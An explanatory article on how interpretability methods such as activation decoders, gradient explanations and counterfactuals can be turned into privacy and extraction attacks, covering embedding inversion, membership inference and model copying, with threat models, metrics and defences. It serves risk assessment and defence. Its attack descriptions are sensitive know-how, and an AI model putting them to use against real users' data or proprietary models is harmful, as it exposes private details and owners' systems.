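# Interpretability techniques as dual-use tools for extraction and privacy attacks

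## What interpretability methods read and what privacy attacks take

Interpretability research in machine learning tries to find out what the numbers inside a trained model represent and why the model produced a given output. Developers use it to debug models, audit them for hidden objectives, and explain individual decisions to the people they affect. Its methods are dual-use because a technique that decodes a model's internal numbers can also decode private material that went into them. Security researchers have used the same or closely related techniques to rebuild users' inputs, work out whether a person's record was in a training set, and copy models that their owners keep secret. A laboratory with a new method therefore has to decide whether to publish it, whether to release the trained tools that come with it, and whether to let outsiders query a model's internals.

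Interpretability and privacy researchers state their problem in almost the same way. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, asked how much of an image can be reconstructed from a vision model's encoding of it. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, describe an adversary who holds a vector, knows which model produced it, and wants the original text. Both start from a vector y = Φ(x), where x is the input and Φ is the model or part of it, and try to recover x. The interpretability researcher normally chose x and learns something about Φ from how much of x can be recovered, whereas the attacker already knows Φ, or can at least query it, and learns x.

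### The numbers behind one question

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Can I take ibuprofen while I'm on lithium?" Anyone who knows that doctors prescribe lithium mainly for bipolar disorder can guess the user's diagnosis, which the question doesn't mention.

The language model behind the chatbot splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the *hidden state* or, often, the activation. Each hidden state depends on its own token and everything before it. The hidden state at the question mark can therefore carry information about the whole sentence, including the probable diagnosis if that helps the model predict a suitable answer.

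An *embedding* is a single vector of fixed length that represents a whole text. The chatbot's operator might compute one for every incoming question and store it in a database, then find similar questions by searching for nearby vectors. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small turns both the lithium question and a longer text into 1,536 numbers. Elaasar and Lopes describe a common assumption in such deployments that an embedding keeps a text's meaning but discards its wording, so no one could recover the text if a company stored only embeddings.

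A *gradient* measures how much an output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. If the operator runs a classifier that flags urgent medical questions, the gradient of the "urgent" score would probably be large at "ibuprofen" and "lithium", because the combination is risky, and small at "can". A heat map shows these gradients as shading over the words. It is one kind of *explanation*, which is information about a prediction that an operator releases alongside it. Other kinds are a table of feature weights and a *counterfactual*, a similar input that would have led to a different result, such as the same question with paracetamol in place of ibuprofen.

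### How researchers read hidden states

The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on hidden states to test whether they carry one piece of information chosen in advance. For example, a researcher collects hidden states from many questions, labels each question as about mental health or not, and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on questions outside its training set, the hidden states carry that information.

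Researchers can find *learned features* without choosing a question in advance. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into a weighted combination of vectors from a dictionary learned during training. Researchers label the features afterwards by inspecting them, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains. On the lithium question, a researcher might find active features that look like "psychiatric medication" or "drug interaction", and would still have to check that those labels fit.

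An *activation decoder* is a language model trained to describe another model's hidden states in words or to answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues built decoders that answer questions (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). A researcher inserts hidden states into the decoder's input and adds a question in plain English, such as "What condition does the user probably have?" *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, which needs no question. One copy of the model turns a hidden state into a short description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions.

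That reward does not favour a description of the model's processing over a copy of what the user typed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues name "input inversion", the verbatim reproduction of the input, as a failure they might have expected, and they observe it in part, since the descriptions sometimes quote sentences from the context. Decoders that answer questions have the same problem. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that a decoder can rebuild the surrounding text and answer from that, in which case a correct answer is no evidence about the model's own reasoning. They wrote training questions that are hard to answer from the text alone, partly to discourage this. Yet the original training recipe of Karvonen and colleagues includes predicting the words that came before a hidden state, which is a form of input reconstruction. These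 researchers treat recovered text as contamination in an experiment, but someone who had obtained the hidden states of the lithium question without the question itself would want that text.

Researchers also use decoders to infer facts about people. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether descriptions of hidden states reveal a blog author's age group and an essay writer's native language. These attributes could help a model predict the next word, though developers have probably not trained the chatbot to state them. An attacker profiling users would run the same test. But the result is the model's estimate, which can be wrong. When an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the model had used spurious cues to represent the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied.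 The decoder also adds errors, usually false details about a correct theme. A researcher who has the original text can catch these errors by comparing it with the description, but an attacker without the text cannot.

### What each attack takes, and from whom

In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) review 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations and sort the attacks by the asset each one targets. Their categories also apply to attacks that exploit hidden states and embeddings.

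*Inversion* means reconstructing all or part of an input from a vector, explanation or output that a model computed from it. An attacker who obtains the stored embedding of the lithium question and recovers the sentence has inverted the embedding. Oksuz and colleagues count inferring only a sensitive attribute, such as "has bipolar disorder", as partial inversion. Either kind of inversion exposes the user, even if the model never trained on the question. Researchers also use "model inversion" for attacks that reconstruct something about a model's training data, which expose the people in that data. These attacks can recover less specific information. According to the taxonomy of machine learning attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classic model inversion yields images that represent a class and resemble the training images without reproducing any of them.

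*Membership inference* means deciding whether a record the attacker already has was in a model's training data. Suppose the chatbot's developer had trained it further on files from a clinic for bipolar disorder. Someone who holds one patient's file, perhaps an employer or an insurer, could test whether the model had been trained on it, and a positive result would show that the person attended the clinic. NIST gives the similar example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where the fact that someone took part is private. The attack can work because training lowers a model's error on the records it learns from, often below its error on other records.

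*Model extraction* means recovering a model's parameters or structure, or building a copy that behaves like it. This harms the developer, and the lithium question matters only as one query among many. Some explanations make the copying much easier. For example, the gradient of a linear model f(x) = w·x + b with respect to its input is w, the model's weights, so an operator who releases one exact gradient as an explanation has released every parameter except the constant b. Extraction can later harm users and people in the training data too, since NIST notes that it is often a step toward other attacks. An attacker who has a copy can use techniques that need a model's internals. Security researchers call access to weights and internals *white-box access*, and access to only what a service returns *black-box access*.

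### Visualisation and attack, 2014 to 2016

Attempts to run neural networks backwards are older than either field in its present form. Mahendran and Vedaldi cite one from 1986. Their own contribution was a general procedure for the image classifiers of the time. Given the code Φ₀ that a network computed for some image, they looked for an image x that minimises

ℓ(Φ(x), Φ₀) + λR(x).

The term ℓ measures how far the candidate image's code is from the target code, R penalises candidates that do not look like natural images, and λ sets the balance between the two. Running the search on each layer in turn showed what that layer retained. The first few layers encoded the picture almost reversibly. All the convolutional layers, which make up most of the network, kept a photographically faithful version that grew fuzzier with depth. The last layer, 1,000 numbers used to choose a category, still preserved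 some visual elements.

In that study, reconstructions from the last layer matched the target code closely, with an average error of 8.5%, but a flamingo could come back as several flamingos of different sizes in different places. When the researchers greatly weakened the penalty R, the codes still matched well, but the images barely resembled natural images. Matching a vector is therefore easier than recovering the input, which matters for interpreting every later reconstruction result. Outside knowledge of what inputs usually look like closes part of the gap.

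Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, replaced the search with a second network trained to do the inversion. They recovered colours and rough contours from the higher layers, and even from the predicted class probabilities. The last result also applies without white-box access, since an ordinary prediction service may return class probabilities. Both papers aimed to understand representations, and none of the 37 works in Mahendran and Vedaldi's reference list is about privacy.

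Model inversion attacks came from a separate line of research. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, a later paper in that line, traces the first one to a linear model that predicted the dose of a medicine, from which the attackers recovered patients' genetic markers. They picked the input values that were most probable given the model's response and whatever else they knew about the patient. Fredrikson and colleagues (2015) then extended the idea to more complex models and presented inversion as a threat to privacy; NIST credits them with introducing model inversion attacks on machine-learning classifiers. The vision and privacy researchers had different aims but arrived at nearly the same mathematics within about a year of each other. Finding the most probable input means maximising a product of two probabilities. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into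 a sum to minimise, with one term for fit to the observed output and one for prior plausibility.

The other two attacks have separate origins. Membership inference began in genetics, where, according to NIST, Homer and colleagues showed how to tell from published genomic statistics whether a person's DNA was in the sample. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) applied the question to trained classifiers, using a second model that learned to recognise how a classifier's predictions differ between inputs it trained on and inputs it did not. Its tests included models trained through commercial services, including Google's. Tramèr and colleagues first demonstrated model stealing against online prediction services. Neither attack began with interpretability research. Researchers later borrowed from it, most clearly for inversion, where Elaasar and Lopes cite both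 vision papers as precedents for their work on text embeddings.

### Methods, artefacts and access

A laboratory can release methods, artefacts or access, and each requires a separate decision. A *method* is knowledge of how to do something, released as a paper or code. An *artefact* is a trained object that others can use as is, such as an activation decoder or a dictionary of learned features. *Access* is an interface that returns internal information about a running model: hidden states, gradients, explanations, or a decoder's descriptions.

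In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* announced training code, trained decoders for several open models, and an interactive demonstration hosted by Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability tools. Much of the research concerned Claude, Anthropic's closed model, but none of the announced decoders was for Claude.

The more an artefact costs to train, the more it adds to its method. Karvonen and colleagues needed about 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor to train a decoder for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours for one with 70 billion. With the code published, withholding the finished decoder would have delayed a competent attacker by days. Natural language autoencoders cost more because training one means running reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model. Anthropic lists this expense among their limitations, and a finished decoder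 saves its user a significant amount of money. An artefact is also narrower than a method, since each decoder is trained for one model. However, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a decoder still works with little loss on lightly fine-tuned descendants of its model, so a decoder for a popular open model may work on many of the customised versions that companies run.

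Access is the only one of the three that its provider can limit and withdraw. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes Neuronpedia's programming interface, which covers two open models and by default allows each user 120 explanation requests an hour. Neuronpedia could lower that limit at any time, but people keep a decoder once they have downloaded it. What an interface exposes depends on whose data it processes. Visitors to Neuronpedia's demonstration submit their own text and receive descriptions of the resulting hidden states. They could compute those states themselves, because both models' weights are public. An interface that returned hidden states or explanations for other people's inputs could expose those people's data, and so could a leak of such records. Oksuz and colleagues find that leaks are one of five routes by which explanations reach attackers.

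Suppose the chatbot that received the lithium question runs on Llama 3.3 70B, one of the two models on Neuronpedia. Anyone can read the paper, download the weights and obtain a decoder. These don't reveal what the user asked, because the hidden states of that conversation exist only on the operator's machines. But if the operator logs them, or sends them to another company's server partway through the computation, anyone who obtains them can use the decoder to read them.

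## Defining the risk before a release

Before a laboratory can judge a release, it has to say what could go wrong and for whom. Oksuz and colleagues recommend that any study of an attack through explanations name the protected asset and exactly what the attack yields. They also distinguish the caller, who queries the model, from the data subject, whose record the explanation concerns, and from the adversary. These can be the same person or three different people. Someone who asks a bank why it refused them a loan is both caller and data subject. A thief who copies the bank's explanation from that person's email is an adversary who never queried the model, so a limit on queries would not have stopped the theft.

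The description also has to cover the adversary's knowledge of the model, the outputs and other relevant data they have, and the number of queries they can make. In Elaasar and Lopes's example for stored embeddings, the adversary has a vector and knows which model produced it. They can send their own texts to that model and use the results to train an inversion model, but they can't see the embedding model's gradients or hidden states. The example excludes adversaries who submit chosen inputs to the victim's own system.

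For the chatbot that received the lithium question, the asset and the data subject depend on the attack. If someone copies the embedding database, the asset is the text of the question and the data subject is the user. In the insurer's membership test, the data subject is the patient and the asset is the fact that they attended the clinic, since the insurer already has the file.

### Why "black-box" is too coarse

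Many studies describe the attacker's access with a single label, white-box or black-box, but services labelled black-box return very different outputs. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, showed that gradient explanations quickly reveal a model even when its weights stay secret. In one test on a small image classifier, a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned only labels. Neither label fits a service that returns gradients, because "black-box" understates what it reveals and "white-box" implies that the attacker has the weights. Oksuz and colleagues therefore record what the attacker knows about the model separately from what the interface returns.

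The term "black-box" can also hide demanding assumptions. Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, describe a black-box membership attack that uses only the predicted label and an explanation. However, the attacker must first calibrate it on at least about 30 records whose membership they already know, and few outsiders would have such a list. Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Please Tell Me More*, also call their setting black-box, but their adversary sees confidence scores and heat maps, and in the main experiments also knows the model's architecture and has data from the same distribution as its training data. Babaei and Wang (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, needed no access to the model, only a set of counterfactuals generated with it, so a company that reviewed only its query interface would miss their attack.

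### Five routes to an explanation

Oksuz and colleagues identify five ways an adversary can get an explanation. The most direct is from the service itself, which returns an explanation for each query, as in the attack by Hamdache and colleagues.

Switching off the explanation feature may not be enough, because attackers can sometimes derive explanations from ordinary predictions. Oksuz and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues, who built substitute explanations for an image classifier that offered none and used them to improve their reconstructions of its inputs.

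An explanation can also reveal personal details after it leaves the service that produced it. *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (Luo, Jiang and Xiao, 2022) uses the example of a loan platform that explains refusals with Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the input features. The attacker submits invented applications to learn how the Shapley values relate to an applicant's details, then obtains a real customer's report and uses its values to infer that customer's details. The report may list only the Shapley values, so a customer who posts it online, or a company that sends it to a contractor, could easily think it harmless.

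Some attacks depend on privileged access. Cohen and Giryes inferred membership from self-influence, a measure of how strongly a training record affects the model's error on that record. Computing it requires access to the model and its training process, which an employee or auditor might have but an ordinary customer would not.

Finally, an operator may release a global artefact, such as a surrogate, which is a simple model that approximates a complicated one across all its inputs. Naretto and colleagues found that surrogates can leak more about which records were in the training data than the original classifier does. Once people have downloaded a surrogate, its owner can't limit how often they query it.

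These routes partly match the choice between releasing a method, an artefact or access. Opening an interface creates the first route, and publishing a surrogate creates the last. Publishing a method mainly helps people who can derive explanations themselves or already hold someone's report. The risk also varies by artefact. A surrogate can itself contain information about training records, whereas the risk from an activation decoder depends mainly on whether hidden states leak.

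### Marginal leakage

A service that returns only predictions already leaks something, so the success of an attack that uses explanations doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. Oksuz and colleagues define the marginal leakage as

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q).

Here M is the success of attack A, o is the model's prediction, e is the explanation, K is the attacker's other knowledge and Q is the query budget. If M instead measures the attacker's error, the order of subtraction is reversed. The two terms may differ only in e. A laboratory could replace e with hidden states or a trained decoder.

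For example, *Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) tested a membership attack on a model that used electrical activity in the brain (EEG) to predict whether a person's eyes were open. The model was trained on part of a dataset of 14,980 records. The attack was right 58% of the time without counterfactuals and 77% with them, so the marginal leakage was 19 percentage points.

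That figure may be a poor measure of what the counterfactuals revealed. Precision, normally the share of "member" verdicts that are right, rose only from 70% to 71%. Ezzeddine and colleagues don't state what share of the tested records were members. It was probably not half, because the attack's accuracy without counterfactuals fell as low as 26% when they trained the model with added noise to protect privacy. On an evenly split test set, an attacker could have reversed every answer and been right 74% of the time.

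The researchers trained the model on 45% of the data and held back 10% for validation. If they tested the attack on those two groups, about 82% of the records were members. An attacker who ignored the model and called a random 63% of the records members would then be 58% accurate, and one who called a random 92% members would be 77% accurate. Precision would be about 70% both times if the researchers averaged it over both verdicts, weighted by group size. They probably did, because recall averaged that way always equals accuracy, and their recall and accuracy figures are identical. The results are therefore consistent with an attack that merely answered "member" more often once it had counterfactuals, though they don't prove that this happened.

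An improvement in the attack itself can also be mistaken for leakage from explanations. Liu and colleagues use heat maps to choose which pixels of an image to alter, then track how the model's confidence changes. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs, allowing at most 0.1% of non-members to be wrongly flagged. An older attack without explanations found 0.5% of the members, and the new attack with one type of heat map found 5.0%. When the researchers ran the new attack without explanations, altering groups of similar pixels instead, it still found 3.9%, so the heat maps accounted for only 1.1 of the 4.5 extra percentage points. On another image collection, CINIC-10, the heat maps accounted for all of the gain. The new attack found 2.1% of members with them and 0.5% without them, the same as the older attack.

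Testing with a weak attack, by contrast, underestimates the risk. When Liu and colleagues used explanations in an attack of the older kind, it found between 0.3% and 0.6% of CIFAR-100 members, depending on the type of explanation. A reviewer who saw only that result would have concluded that explanations were harmless. It is fairer to compare the best known attack that uses the release with the best known attack that does not.

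The risk also depends on the attacker's resources. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes a strong attack that compares the target with other models that the attacker trains. Liu and colleagues added explanations to this attack and tested it on CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes. For an attacker with 16 comparison models, the share of members found more than doubled, from 1.1% to 2.6%. With 256 models, it rose from 7.2% to 8.3%, a relative increase of about 15%.

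### Measures of membership inference

Average accuracy, the share of membership guesses that are right, can hide serious harm to a few people. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks that both have an average accuracy of 50.05%. The first is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else. The second has a 50.05% chance of being right about any user. Only the first seriously harms anyone. They also tested a real attack that treats records with low error as members. It was 60% accurate on a test set split evenly between members and non-members. Among the 1% of records it was most confident were members, it was right only 48% of the time, though it was much better at recognising non-members.

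AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, is the probability that an attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC doesn't depend on one chosen threshold, but it averages over false-positive rates too high for an attack to be useful. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, removing the heat maps lowered AUC only from 0.938 to 0.935, while the share of members found at the 0.1% false-positive limit fell from 5.0% to 3.9%.

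That last measure is the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. Carlini and colleagues argue for it because an attack that reliably exposes even a few people has succeeded. *LeakBoost* (2026) also uses it and treats AUC as supplementary. The measure needs a large test set, since at a 0.1% false-positive rate, 1,000 non-members allow only one false positive. A reviewer also can't use it alone to work out how likely a flagged person is to be a member, because that depends on how common members are among the people tested.

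An average can also conceal differences between records. Oksuz and colleagues note that outliers and difficult examples repeatedly leak more, and they ask researchers to report how results vary. If an attack first selects vulnerable records, they also ask what share of records it covers and whether a real attacker could make the same selection.

### Measures of inversion

Exact match is the share of texts that an attacker recovers in full. Elaasar and Lopes ignore capitalisation and surrounding spaces when they count it. A low rate isn't reassuring, because an attacker can recover sensitive details without recovering the whole text. In a test on clinical notes, *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) reports that 26% of the notes were recovered exactly, but 89% of patients' full names were. The names were fake, inserted by researchers into anonymised notes, but an attacker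 would have recovered real names in the same way.

Text similarity metrics give credit for partial recovery. Token F1 measures how many words two texts share, BLEU counts matching sequences of words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both. BERTScore uses a language model to compare words in context. These scores can be high even when almost none of the reconstructions match the original text exactly. One set of reconstructions in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) had a token F1 of 79 out of 100 and an exact-match rate of 1%.

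None of these scores measures whether the private part of a prompt was recovered. Suppose an attacker reconstructs the lithium question as "Can I take ibuprofen while I'm on warfarin?" Seven of the eight words are right, for a token F1 of 88, but the clue to the user's diagnosis is missing. "Is ibuprofen safe for a lithium patient?" scores only 27 but reveals the diagnosis. *Privacy-Preserving LLM Embedding Transmission for End-Cloud Collaboration* (2025) makes the same point about BLEU and adds a score based on meaning. Such a score handles paraphrases better, but Elaasar and Lopes caution that even a high BERTScore doesn't measure whether names, numbers or personal attributes were recovered. A reviewer has to count those separately.

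Oksuz and colleagues give similar advice for other kinds of data. A blurred face may still identify someone, and a high image-similarity score may mostly reflect the background. They also recommend comparing attribute guesses with what an attacker could have guessed beforehand. If 90% of a clinic's patients have bipolar disorder, an attacker who infers the diagnosis correctly 90% of the time may have learned nothing from the model.

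### Measures of extraction

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a copied model's accuracy on the task from its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the target model. Suppose the target classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly. A copy that gets all 100 right agrees with the target on only 90, while a copy that gives the same 90 right answers and the same 10 wrong ones agrees on all 100. A competitor who wants a working product would prefer the more accurate copy, but an attacker preparing further attacks would prefer the more faithful one, because attacks that work on it are more likely to work on the target.

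Fidelity depends on which inputs the researchers test. A decision tree, for example, may have branches that no ordinary test record reaches, so a copy can score perfectly and still lack them. Oksuz and colleagues report that Khouna and colleagues therefore also tested their copies on points spread evenly across all possible inputs. The strictest standard is agreement on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues prove that checking this is NP-hard for neural networks, even with access to both sets of weights, which means no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

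A fidelity score needs to be reported with the number of queries used to reach it, since explanations often help an attacker mainly by reducing that number. Oksuz and colleagues recommend plotting fidelity against queries and, where possible, counting the model's internal evaluations as well as the attacker's requests. With some explanation methods, a service runs the model many times to answer a single request.

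## Explanations shown to users of a model

An operator can keep hidden states on its own machines, but it produces explanations for other people, and sometimes it has little choice. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) cites the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as requiring explanations of automated decisions that significantly affect someone. The risk depends heavily on the type of explanation. Some help an attacker copy the model, others consist of training records, and a few let an attacker infer private details about the person who received them.

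Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers and from models that use tables of data, such as census or credit records. Oksuz and colleagues found little mature work on text or language models, so the measured rates may not hold for a chatbot. But one risk to a chatbot's users is clear without experiments, because a heat map drawn as shading over the lithium question contains the question, and anyone who obtains the map can read it.

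### Copying a model from gradients and feature weights

One exact gradient reveals the weights of a linear model because the gradient is the same for every input. A neural network's gradient varies, but in a common type of network it varies in a regular way. Milli and colleagues analysed networks with one hidden layer, which compute

f(x) = w₁ max(A₁·x, 0) + … + wₕ max(Aₕ·x, 0).

Each of the h terms is one hidden unit. Unit i contributes nothing while Aᵢ·x is negative and switches on when Aᵢ·x becomes positive. The gradient is the sum of wᵢAᵢ over the units that are on, so when the input crosses a point where only unit i switches on or off, the gradient jumps by plus or minus wᵢAᵢ. An attacker who sees every jump has most of what they need to rebuild the network.

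Milli and colleagues proved that the number of queries required grows only as h log h, provided that the vectors Aᵢ are linearly independent. This number doesn't depend on d, the number of input features, because each gradient contains d numbers. An attacker who sees only ordinary predictions needs at least on the order of d times h queries. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, so gradients could reduce the number of queries by a factor of hundreds. The proof doesn't cover deeper networks, and Milli and colleagues left open whether it could be extended to them.

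In experiments described by Oksuz and colleagues, the saving in queries fell from a hundredfold on a small image classifier to roughly tenfold on two larger networks with a lower accuracy target. They also describe a study by Miura and colleagues in which the attacker had no real images and queried the model with artificial ones. Copying a CIFAR-10 classifier to 81% accuracy took 20 million queries without gradients and 2.5 million with them, though an operator would still have a good chance of noticing 2.5 million queries.

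Many explanation tools average or otherwise process gradients before showing them. In Miura and colleagues' tests, two such methods still helped the attacker on simpler image collections but were less useful on CIFAR-10. Other tools, such as LIME and SHAP, score each feature's contribution to the prediction. An attacker can use these scores to choose which features to vary in the next query. With 100 queries, an earlier attack by Oksuz and colleagues produced a close copy of a simple model for breast cancer data. The attack did not work on images because pixel-by-pixel scores were too uninformative.

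These comparisons don't always isolate the effect of the explanations, but one by Yan and colleagues nearly does. They trained copies of a target model to reproduce either its predictions alone or both its predictions and its explanations. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the explanations raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and 1.53 on pictures of clothing. On the harder CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets, the gains reached 9.25 and 7.45 points. Explanations probably helped less on the easy tasks because predictions alone already produced good copies.

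One defence is to alter each explanation slightly before release. Yan and colleagues tested this against a related attack and found that it changed the copy's accuracy by only 0.49 points on a collection of house-number photographs and 0.65 on CIFAR-10. An operator can't judge such a defence by looking at the altered explanations, because a copying algorithm can still use most of a heat map that has visibly changed.

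### Counterfactuals and the decision boundary

Most people would find a gradient hard to use, but a counterfactual tells them what would have led to a different decision. Aïvodji and colleagues give an example in which a model uses US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It predicts a lower income for a 33-year-old woman with an associate degree, no capital gains and a 40-hour week. In one counterfactual, she has a doctorate, $33,703 in capital gains and a 39-hour week, with her other details unchanged, and the model predicts an income above $50,000.

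For an input x₀ and a desired outcome y, the usual method looks for the point c that minimises

L(B(c), y) + |c − x₀|,

where B is the model. The term L is large until the model gives c the desired outcome, and the second term keeps c close to the original. An ordinary prediction tells an attacker which side of the decision boundary one point lies on. A counterfactual adds a point on the opposite side, often close to the boundary, so the attacker also learns roughly where the boundary runs.

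According to Oksuz and colleagues, the copies that Aïvodji and colleagues built from counterfactuals agreed with the target on about 93% of census records after 1,000 queries. The attacker knew only how common each value of each feature was. About three-quarters of the people in this dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a copy that always predicted a low income would probably agree with a good model at least three-quarters of the time. The attack clearly improves on that, but by less than 93% might suggest. Better evidence of its strength is that, even with no knowledge of the data's distribution, it could outperform an ordinary attack given the distribution and eight times as many labels.

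Many tools return several different counterfactuals so that people can choose the easiest change for them, but this variety also shows an attacker more of the model's decision boundary. Later attacks needed less guesswork. Wang and colleagues requested a counterfactual and then a counterfactual of that counterfactual, which gave them points close to the boundary on both sides. Khouna and colleagues recovered decision trees and random forests exactly, often with far fewer queries than an earlier method. Their attack requires locally optimal counterfactuals, meaning that no point near the counterfactual would change the decision with a smaller alteration to the original input.

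Query limits protect less as attacks need fewer queries. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that a low-volume attack can look like normal use, and that an attacker can spread requests over several accounts. Another defense is to generate the counterfactuals with differential privacy, which adds calibrated randomness so that no single record has much influence on the result. In a test that Oksuz and colleagues describe, this reduced extraction towards the level seen without counterfactuals, and the counterfactuals kept some of their usefulness. But a refused loan applicant would get vaguer or less reliable advice.

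### Why explanations differ for training records

Explanations can also reveal whose records were used to train the model. Shokri, Strobel and Zick showed in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) that the variance of a gradient explanation across features tends to be lower for records in the training set than for other records.

This happens because training pushes the decision boundary away from the records the model learns from. Near the boundary, a small change in a feature can alter the prediction a lot, so the gradient has large values. Far from the boundary, the prediction hardly moves, so the values are all close to zero and their variance is low. For example, if a logistic regression model gives a record probability p, the gradient for feature j is p(1 − p)wⱼ. At p = 0.5, this is 0.25wⱼ. At p = 0.99, it is about 0.01wⱼ, or 25 times smaller. An attacker can therefore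 choose a threshold and guess that every record with a lower variance is a member.

In this example, an attacker who already knows p learns nothing more about membership from the gradient, because its size depends only on p and on weights that are the same for everyone. Shokri and colleagues found something similar in neural networks. Attacks that combined explanations, predictions and the model's error did no better than attacks using the best of these alone, and they found no sign that explanations helped an attacker who already knew the error. The variance matters most when a service releases an explanation and a label but no confidence score.

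The attack worked on only two of the six datasets they tried:

| Dataset | Features | Model's accuracy on training / test records | Did explanation variance reveal membership? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital stays | 6,170 | 98% / 52% | Yes |
| Shopping histories | 600 | 100% / 75% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 97% / 29% | No |
| CIFAR-10 images | 3,072 | 93% / 53% | No |
| Diabetic hospital patients | 127 | 64% / 61% | No |
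| Census income | 14 | 85% / 85% | No |

The models for diabetic patients and census income performed about as well on new records as on their training records, so there was little difference for any attack to detect. The image models had memorised much more, but the variance differed so much from one image to another that a single threshold couldn't separate members from non-members.

Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, largely overcame that obstacle by judging each image separately. Their attacker trains some comparison models with the image and some without it, then checks which group's explanations have a variance closer to the target model's. They tested the attack on large image models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, using explanations that multiply each pixel by its gradient. It found 12.0% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, while a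 single threshold on the same models found 1.1%, barely better than chance. The earlier study's failure on images was therefore at least partly due to a weak attack. But Huang and colleagues describe their attacks only as competitive with one that uses the model's error, so they haven't shown that explanations add to the risk when an attacker can calculate that error.

Shokri and colleagues also tested LIME and SmoothGrad, which query the model on many altered copies of an input and combine the results. Membership attacks on these explanations did no better than chance. The evidence for LIME is weak because LIME is slow to compute, so the researchers had to use smaller models trained on 1,000 records. On the shopping data, even the gradient attack failed in this smaller test, so the LIME attack's failure is little evidence that LIME is safe. The Texas data provides better evidence, because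 the gradient attack succeeded there while the LIME attack failed. Liu and colleagues later ran successful attacks with both methods, although much of their improvement on CIFAR-100 came from the attack procedure.

The distance to a record's nearest counterfactual can also hint at membership in the training data. If training pushes the decision boundary away from members, their nearest counterfactuals should tend to be further away. Oksuz and colleagues report that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested an attack based on this with several datasets and counterfactual methods. In one combination, on home-equity credit applications, the attack had an AUC of 0.679 and found 5.13% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. In several combinations on census and diabetes data, it performed close to chance.

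Even the better result may identify few people with confidence. If half the people an attacker tests are members, about 84% of those flagged at this rate are members. If only one in a hundred is a member, about 5% of those flagged are. The extra evidence could still be useful to an insurer that already suspected a particular patient was a member.

### Defences against membership attacks

An operator can defend a model by altering its predictions or its explanations. The MemGuard defence adds misleading noise to confidence scores but leaves explanations unchanged. Oksuz and colleagues report that when Liu and colleagues tested their attack against MemGuard, the attack's AUC remained between 0.872 and 0.885 for four types of explanation. An operator that releases both scores and explanations has to test them together, because an attacker can use whichever is less protected.

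In DeepLeak, Benhmida and colleagues studied 15 explanation methods for image classifiers and tried altering the explanations in three ways: capping extreme values (clipping), removing some values (masking) and adding calibrated noise. Oksuz and colleagues report that these changes reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%. DeepLeak also found that an explanation's properties, such as its sensitivity to small changes in the input, predicted leakage better than the name of the method did. An operator could therefore measure these properties in its own explanations instead of relying on a list of safe and unsafe methods.

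These results are encouraging but apply only to membership inference. Small alterations barely affected extraction in Yan and colleagues' tests, so a setting that protects training records may not protect the model. Oksuz and colleagues warn that researchers often test such defences against attackers who don't adapt. An attacker who can request many noisy versions of an explanation may be able to average out the noise.

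### Explanations that contain training records

Some explanations consist of training records, so they reveal membership directly. For example, a lender might justify a refusal by showing the past applicants who most influenced the decision. Shokri and colleagues requested such an explanation for every training record and checked whether the record appeared in its own explanation. When each explanation contained five records, this happened for 63% of records in the diabetic patient data, 21% in the census data and 24% in a collection of dog and fish photographs. The attacker can be certain that these records are members, since only training records can appear in an explanation.

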